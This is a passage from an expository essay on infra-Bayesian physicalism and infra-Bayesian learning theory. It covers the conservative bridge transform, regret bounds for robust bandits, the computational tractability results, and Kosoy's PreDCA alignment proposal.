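In the earlier example of a lamp that can be lit only if a program outputs 0 or 1, the liberal transform allowed 16 combinations of correct world, open worlds and lamp state. The conservative transform allows only five, in which all three outputs stay open when the lamp is dark and exactly two stay open when it is lit. The agent can now be certain that a dark lamp gives no information about the output, so it can also prefer that a program not run. This lets the agent that hates the red room keep the preferences its designer chose.

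The conservative transform has roughly the drawback that Kosoy and Appel had declined to accept in 2021. Narrowing a hypothesis can add new possibilities about what is running, which never happens under the liberal transform. For example, take a universe with one physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. If the agent's hypothesis then narrows to "the output is 1", it becomes certain that the program is running, a possibility it had previously excluded. The liberal transform leaves that possibility open from the start.

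Kosoy thinks the old principle still contains a truth about learning, which is that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. Applying the conservative transform amounts to assuming that a program isn't running unless something in the hypothesis requires it to be. This default is reasonable, but no experiment can confirm it, which limits the guarantees that anyone could prove about an agent that relies on it.

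Letting agents object to programs being run creates a new difficulty. On this theory, a detailed simulation of a suffering person would be a suffering person. An agent that cares about this has good reason to rely on rough predictions about people instead, but it may then avoid computations that it needs to learn from. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that the agent might have to ignore such harm on a single trusted computer. This exception is uncomfortable because the theory had only just become able to count that harm.

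### What the physical state is for

A reader of the 2021 article asked what the physical states contribute. The calculation discards them before the agent compares policies, so the reader asked why it shouldn't start with a prior over computational worlds alone.

Kosoy answered that such a prior would contain no information about which facts are manifest, and both the loss and the choice of policy depend on those facts. One could put a prior directly on pairs of computational worlds and manifest facts, but the choice of prior matters, and the natural way to get a good one is to favour simple theories of physics and then apply the bridge transform. While writing the reply, however, Kosoy realised that favouring simple beliefs about the pairs, using only beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged, might be nearly equivalent.

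The 2025 version largely incorporates the reader's point. It defines a hypothesis as a belief about computational worlds and manifest facts, subject to two conditions. The correct world must be among those the hypothesis leaves open, and the hypothesis must allow any of those worlds to be the correct one. Physical states can still be used to construct hypotheses, and the conservative transform can construct every valid hypothesis from some set of physical states. Physics therefore still affects which hypotheses count as simple, but it is no longer part of what a hypothesis is about.

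### Whether agents would agree about what is running

Agents with different knowledge can disagree about which programs are running, since whatever an agent is certain of counts as manifest. Kosoy hoped to answer this with a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people who start from the same probabilities, and whose current opinions are common knowledge, can't disagree. Cartesian agents don't start from the same probabilities, because each one's prior describes the world from its own position. Physicalist agents could share a prior, so Kosoy conjectured to Filan that those living in the same universe would come to agree, but nobody has proved this.

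The question is more pressing under the conservative transform. In the counterexample above, someone who doesn't know the program's output is certain that the program isn't running, while someone who knows the output is certain that the program is running. Under the liberal transform, the first person would only be unsure. The example is unfair in one way, because a universe with a single physical state cannot contain either person or any record of what they have learned. An agreement theorem would have to show that such records always resolve the conflict.

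### Dependence on the prior

A physicalist prior allows every kind of link between computation and physics, including no link, and relies on evidence to favour the right ones. How quickly that happens depends on which links count as simple, and the 2021 article left this undefined. Kosoy called finding the "ultimate prior" for general intelligence a big open problem. Kosoy also worried that Cartesian agents might save perhaps a hundred bits by believing that they live in a simulation, which would make them consider the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the truth. The case for physicalism depends on its avoiding gaps of that size, and nobody can check whether it does until someone defines the prior.

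Some Cartesian agents might not need the theory. Kosoy told Filan that, unlike AIXI, an agent with access to an external computer might be able to run a short version of its own program there, use that to define physicalist hypotheses, and so discover physicalism for itself. The theory would then have less of an advantage as a design, but Kosoy thought it would still be needed to predict what such an agent would come to believe.

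### How few people can check it

Many readers couldn't assess any of this. One who wanted to understand the theory reported facing "a giant wall of math" with no intuition to guide them. Another forgot each symbol soon after it was defined and asked Kosoy to explain the monotonicity principle without symbols. Readers who tried could make some progress, and one posted a plain-language reconstruction of the bridge transform with a worked example. In 2022 a job was also advertised for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism, and a series of videos for beginners followed.

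The difficulty limits how much we can infer from the lack of further objections, though it doesn't count against the theorems, whose proofs anyone can read. Kosoy reported after a year that no new problems had turned up, but few other people could have found one. The main repair also came from Kosoy, so the theory has had less independent testing than logical induction, whose critics included several people able to prove their own results.

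### A theory of belief that restricts values

The 2021 version of infra-Bayesian physicalism prohibits a class of ordinary human preferences as a by-product of how the agent represents its ignorance about computation. An exact theory of rationality usually isn't supposed to restrict an agent's goals. The standard axioms for expected utility require only that preferences be consistent with one another, and the definition of logical induction doesn't involve goals.

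The conflict is better evidence against the liberal transform than against human values, because the mathematics allows an alternative, the conservative transform. This transform gives up one attractive property but keeps others. For example, applying it to its own output changes nothing, and mixing valid hypotheses produces another valid one. The conflict also resembles Gaifman's demand in logical induction, because Kosoy and Appel found a direct tension between two reasonable wishes: that more detail should only ever narrow an agent's beliefs, and that an agent should sometimes be sure a program isn't running.

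The repair doesn't make the theory neutral about values. A physicalist agent still can't care how many identical copies of a person suffer, or whether a diamond is real or simulated. Someone who cares about these things has to reject the theory's account of what exists, because no change to the bridge transform will fix this.

The choice between the two transforms may eventually depend on which one lets agents learn well. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap, and proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. If agents could learn well only with the liberal transform, there would be a much stronger argument for restoring the monotonicity principle.

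## Finite guarantees and attempts at practical use, 2023 onwards

Since 2023, researchers have proved finite-time learning guarantees for the older, Cartesian form of infra-Bayesianism. In each round, the agent picks an action, sees an outcome and collects a reward, and the theorems bound how much it can lose over a stated number of rounds. None of them uses the bridge transform, so they don't supply the learning theory that infra-Bayesian physicalism lacks.

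### What low regret leaves open

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) asked how much infra-Bayesianism had improved on ordinary learning theory. The article accompanied the less technical *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. Matolcsi concluded that the provable guarantees were "pretty weak" but that the theory plausibly brought better ones closer.

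An ordinary learner with low regret in every environment it considers can still behave absurdly in others. Suppose the good action has a loss of 0, the bad action has a loss of 1, and the learner considers only environments in which each observation is an independent random draw. Matolcsi describes a learner that starts with the bad action and repeats it for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. If the observations come from a fair coin, the pattern soon breaks, and the learner takes the bad action only twice on average. Its regret is therefore tiny in the environments it considers, but if the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever.

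Adding the alternating world to the hypotheses leaves the same problem with other sequences. Matolcsi's next example marks the square-free numbers, which are those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. An infra-Bayesian agent can protect itself here with a law that describes part of the sequence. To illustrate with invented losses, suppose the sequence has a 1 at every square-free position, and each 1 the agent observes adds 10 to the loss from its own action. The agent's law is that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, and the agent knows nothing about the rest.

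| Situation | Average cost per turn |
|---|---|
| Worst case under the law, good action | 6.67 |
| Square-free sequence, good action | 6.08 |
| Square-free sequence, bad action | 7.08 |

An agent that took the bad action in response to this sequence would lose more than the law's worst case, so its regret would be high. An agent with low regret under this one incomplete law therefore cannot make this mistake.

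The protection disappears when events turn out better than the agent's laws guarantee. Matolcsi imagines someone who has learned that a hot stove always burns and who expects the worst of everything else. One day the rain stops and the person finds a coin in their pocket. They are now so far ahead of the worst case that they could touch the stove and still do no worse than their law guaranteed, so low regret doesn't rule out touching it.

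A possible repair is to add laws that limit the average harm from everything other than the stove. Matolcsi objects that no averaging period works. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent may not have time to test the law. For example, to check whether stoves turn things to gold in the second half of a life, it would have to spend the first half getting burned.

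Choosing the best policy for a given prior does not always help. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a promise in Morse code that the bad action will bring a large reward later. An agent whose prior gives such promises substantial probability takes the bad action, gets nothing, and then reads a longer promise. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but such a prior might also prevent it for an ordinary Bayesian.

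Matolcsi admits that these agents are contrived, and training might never produce one. But if a guarantee allows them, something else has to exclude them. Both theories also lack a good account of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences.

### Bounds for a stated number of rounds

The learning results of 2020 promised only that regret would eventually become small. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis, proved how fast this happens in one family of problems. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is one in which an agent repeatedly chooses an "arm" and nothing it does changes its later options. In the simplest version, each arm has one unknown distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it in every round. The adversary may take into account everything that has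 happened so far. The agent's regret after N rounds is

N × (highest worst-case expected reward of any arm) − (expected total reward it earns)

where the adversary makes the second amount as low as the credal sets allow.

Kosoy gives a deliberately simple traffic-light example. Two roads leave a residential area, one for a beach and one for a cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day the agent sets the lights at the two crossings and tries to keep waiting times short. Traffic on the third road has a fixed but unknown average, and so does the total number of leisure trips. How those trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights, so the agent doesn't try to model this split. Regret is measured against the best setting for the worst possible split, and Kosoy's theorem implies that over N days it grows roughly as √N. With 100 times as many days,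 total regret is about ten times as large, and average regret per day falls to about a tenth.

The theorem needs four assumptions.

1. A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm, not the full distribution.
2. It does so with equations, such as "beach and cinema trips add up to this number on average", and not with inequalities.
3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too sharply.
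4. A limited number of parameters, entering the equations linearly, describes the whole collection of hypotheses.

The second assumption excludes some ordinary beliefs. The earlier example of an incomplete model, in which a noisy sensor gives every reading at least 10% of the time, uses inequalities. Kosoy proved that these can make learning much slower. For one simple family of inequalities about a point in a D-dimensional ball, every learner's regret can grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). If D is 21, this is N^0.9, so 100 times as many rounds might reduce average regret by only 37%.

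### One bound in numbers

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, dropped most of these restrictions. Their hypotheses can assign any convex sets of distributions to the agent's actions. For T rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, their main theorem is

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

- β limits the total error in the agent's predictions. It counts a prediction as wrong only to the extent that it falls outside what the true hypothesis allows.
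- dec(ε) is the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it is the regret per round that the agent may have to accept because some hypotheses are within a distance ε of its predictions, so that it can't yet tell them apart.
- α limits how far the rewards the agent predicts can exceed the rewards it gets, added up over all rounds.
- δ is the chance that one of these limits fails. The last term allows for the reward the agent might then lose.

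The predictions come from a market, an idea for which Appel and Kosoy credit the 2017 account of logical induction among other sources. It works much like Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, with a bettor for each hypothesis and a limit on what any bettor can win. An additional bettor, the pessimist, profits when the market expects too much reward. With n hypotheses, the market gives

β ≤ ln(2n/δ) and α ≤ √T · (1.67 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

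Doubling the number of hypotheses therefore adds only about 0.7 to the limit on β.

The remaining term depends on the problem. For bandits like those in the thesis, Appel and Kosoy prove that

dec(ε) ≤ 16 · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WZ) · ε · ln(1/ε)

Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and W is the number of independent equations each one imposes. The number s measures the angle at which those equations intersect the set of possible outcomes. When the angle is shallow, a small error about the equations can greatly change the worst case. R measures how unevenly the agent's actions reveal differences between hypotheses. Kosoy proved that regret must sometimes rise as s shrinks or R grows, so neither appears in the regret bound merely because of how the bound was proved.

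This example assumes 1,000 hypotheses and favourable values for the other quantities, with Z = 2 and W = R = s = 1. It sets δ = 1/√T.

| Rounds | Limit on β | ε | Limit on average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14.5 | 0.0038 | 1.93 |
| 100 million | 16.8 | 0.00041 | 0.29 |
| 10 billion | 19.1 | 0.000044 | 0.04 |

The limit in the first row is useless, since an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't fall short by more than 1 a round. At one decision a second, 100 million rounds take about three years and 10 billion take over 300. Almost all of the limit comes from the first term, which has a large constant. The agent may do far better than the limit, because the theorem covers the worst hypothesis and the most hostile adversary.

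The bound is loose, but it gives a number of rounds after which the agent's average regret is below a chosen level for every hypothesis in the collection. The critics of logical induction wanted a uniform guarantee of this sort, whereas the known limits on a trader's gains restrict how many mistakes occur but not when. The guarantee is possible here because the collection is finite or has few dimensions, while a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders.

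Appel and Kosoy also partly answer the question, left open in 2020, of which collections of hypotheses are learnable. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough prediction method, then its regret grows no faster than T^c for some c below 1. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The proved upper and lower bounds on regret are still far apart. When dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

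They add a result for worlds where no adversary chooses the worst distribution. Several hypotheses may be true at once, and an agent with low regret earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees. This bound is only as good as the agent's best true hypothesis, so it doesn't help the person with the stove and the coin.

The same methods cover problems in which actions affect what the agent faces next, as long as everything resets at the end of each episode. The upper bound on regret grows roughly as √T over T episodes, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound becomes about 10 times as large instead of about 22 times. Because of the resets, no mistake is permanent, so this result doesn't address traps either.

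### How much computing the bounds need

Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper deals with computing time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case of robust bandits (the newer name for imprecise bandits) that can be handled in polynomial time with regret of about √T. In this case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations whose solution set is not nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

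A simpler version of their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the true equations. It chooses an arm, plays it for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The algorithm is optimistic about each arm until it has learned otherwise, so it learns something whenever an arm does worse than expected. For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000, which gives 100 blocks. This version has regret of about T^(2/3), and a more elaborate one reaches √T.

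If the adversary always picks outcomes from one part of the permitted set, the algorithm's ellipsoid covers only that part, and the algorithm never learns about the rest. This is harmless because the agent's rewards don't depend on outcomes the adversary never picks.

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. They conclude that their case lies at the boundary of what is tractable. Most of the problems covered by the 2025 bounds may therefore be learnable in a reasonable number of rounds but not in a reasonable amount of computing time.

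A slow learner can count as polynomial-time by postponing its long calculations until it has so much data that they are short in proportion, and its average regret still goes to zero. Kosoy and Pathak's definition of an efficient learner closes this loophole by requiring regret to stay below T^(1−a) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed a above zero. The loophole also affects older results, because a proof that an efficient reasoner succeeds in the limit can mean very little unless it also specifies a rate.

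### PreDCA

Kosoy's main attempt to use physicalism itself is PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a plan for an AI that assists its user without being told who the user is or what the user wants. Kosoy presented it in a video talk in 2022. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) restated it in more common terms so that readers could compare it with other proposals.

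The AI first uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs. It looks among these for its own precursors, roughly the agents whose choices determined whether the AI would exist. It then selects a group of precursors that probably contains the user, infers their goals, and picks the policy that best serves them.

To infer the goals of a program G, the AI considers many possible utility functions and gives each one, U, the weight

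2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well as G, judged by U]

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. A utility function gets a high weight if it is simple and if G is unusually good at achieving it. For example, suppose a 10-bit utility function is one by which only one random policy in 2¹⁰ matches the user. Its weight is 1. Under a 30-bit alternative, only one policy in 2²⁵ matches the user, which makes the user look more capable, but its weight is just 1/32. The extra success doesn't make up for the 20 extra bits. The denominator is the same kind of probability that Kosoy and Appel used in 2021 to define physicalist intelligence.

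PreDCA has the same gaps as physicalism, including the lack of a definite prior, a practical algorithm and a proof that the agent learns. In its original form, it could also attribute to the user only preferences that obey the monotonicity principle. Kosoy worried most that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes, a question that only more mathematical research could settle. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, expected that Kosoy already knew of the critique's objections and planned to solve those that were real obstacles.

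LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on the subject, lists an August 2022 proposal to test the theory's definition of an agent, but no later report of results. PreDCA shows how someone could use a finished version of physicalism, but it is not yet evidence that physicalism works.

### Who supports the work

Infra-Bayesian ideas also reached David Dalrymple, known as davidad, whose plan for AI alignment appears in the same index. Kosoy and Pathak cite Dalrymple for examples of situations in which single probabilities aren't enough. Dalrymple went on to direct the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Appel and Kosoy thank ARIA, among other funders, for supporting their work on regret bounds. This funding is evidence of interest in the mathematics, but not that anyone has adopted the theory in a working system.

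MIRI, where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, ended its agent foundations work in 2024. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it prioritised policy and public communication instead. This was a judgement about how much time remained, so it is weak evidence about whether the theories are correct or could eventually be useful. MIRI also helped fund Kosoy's thesis and the 2025 paper.

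Kosoy's group has continued its work. By October 2026, Kosoy was in the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa, and Kosoy and Pathak were both members of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a research organisation based in Delaware. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, links to a January 2026 call for people to work under Kosoy's mentorship. In its recent papers, the group has concentrated on learning theory, where it can prove results, and left physicalism for later.

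### Arguments about relevance

Kosoy and Pathak argue that their work is relevant because agents have to learn about one another. Such agents may face opponents they never considered, like the two AIXIs that share a world. AI systems and the people they are supposed to serve face the same difficulty, since each has only partial information about the others. Kosoy and Pathak therefore think that alignment may need efficient learners that don't assume realizability, and they call their result "a small step in that direction". Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, makes a similar case for infra-Bayesianism.

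This is a strong argument for studying the problem but a weaker one for infra-Bayesianism in particular, because other theories also don't assume realizability. The usual alternative is to compare a learner with the best strategy in some fixed class, with no assumptions about the environment. Kosoy and Pathak reply that such guarantees are hard to obtain beyond simple prediction. For bandits with infinitely many possible policies they are often impossible, and for reinforcement learning they usually require far too much data. Infra-Bayesian regret is easier to control because the agent has to match only what a true hypothesis guarantees, not the best it could have done, which is also why Matolcsi's agent may touch the stove.

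According to a participant in an online discussion, Kosoy has suggested that understanding ideal infra-Bayesian agents could also give insight into real systems, even though real agents will at best approximate them, just as they at best approximate Bayesian ones. The participant was less sure, and could imagine that the first AI systems able to threaten the world would not be very coherent. The regret bounds can't settle the question, because they concern algorithms designed to meet them. They are also still theory built on theory, while Shah's argument about levels concerned working systems.

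Matolcsi proposed that the next step should be to describe which laws an agent would need to perform well in realistic environments. The newer bounds make this more pressing because they are better when the collection of hypotheses is small, while the agent in the stove example needs a collection rich enough to explain most of the good things that happen.
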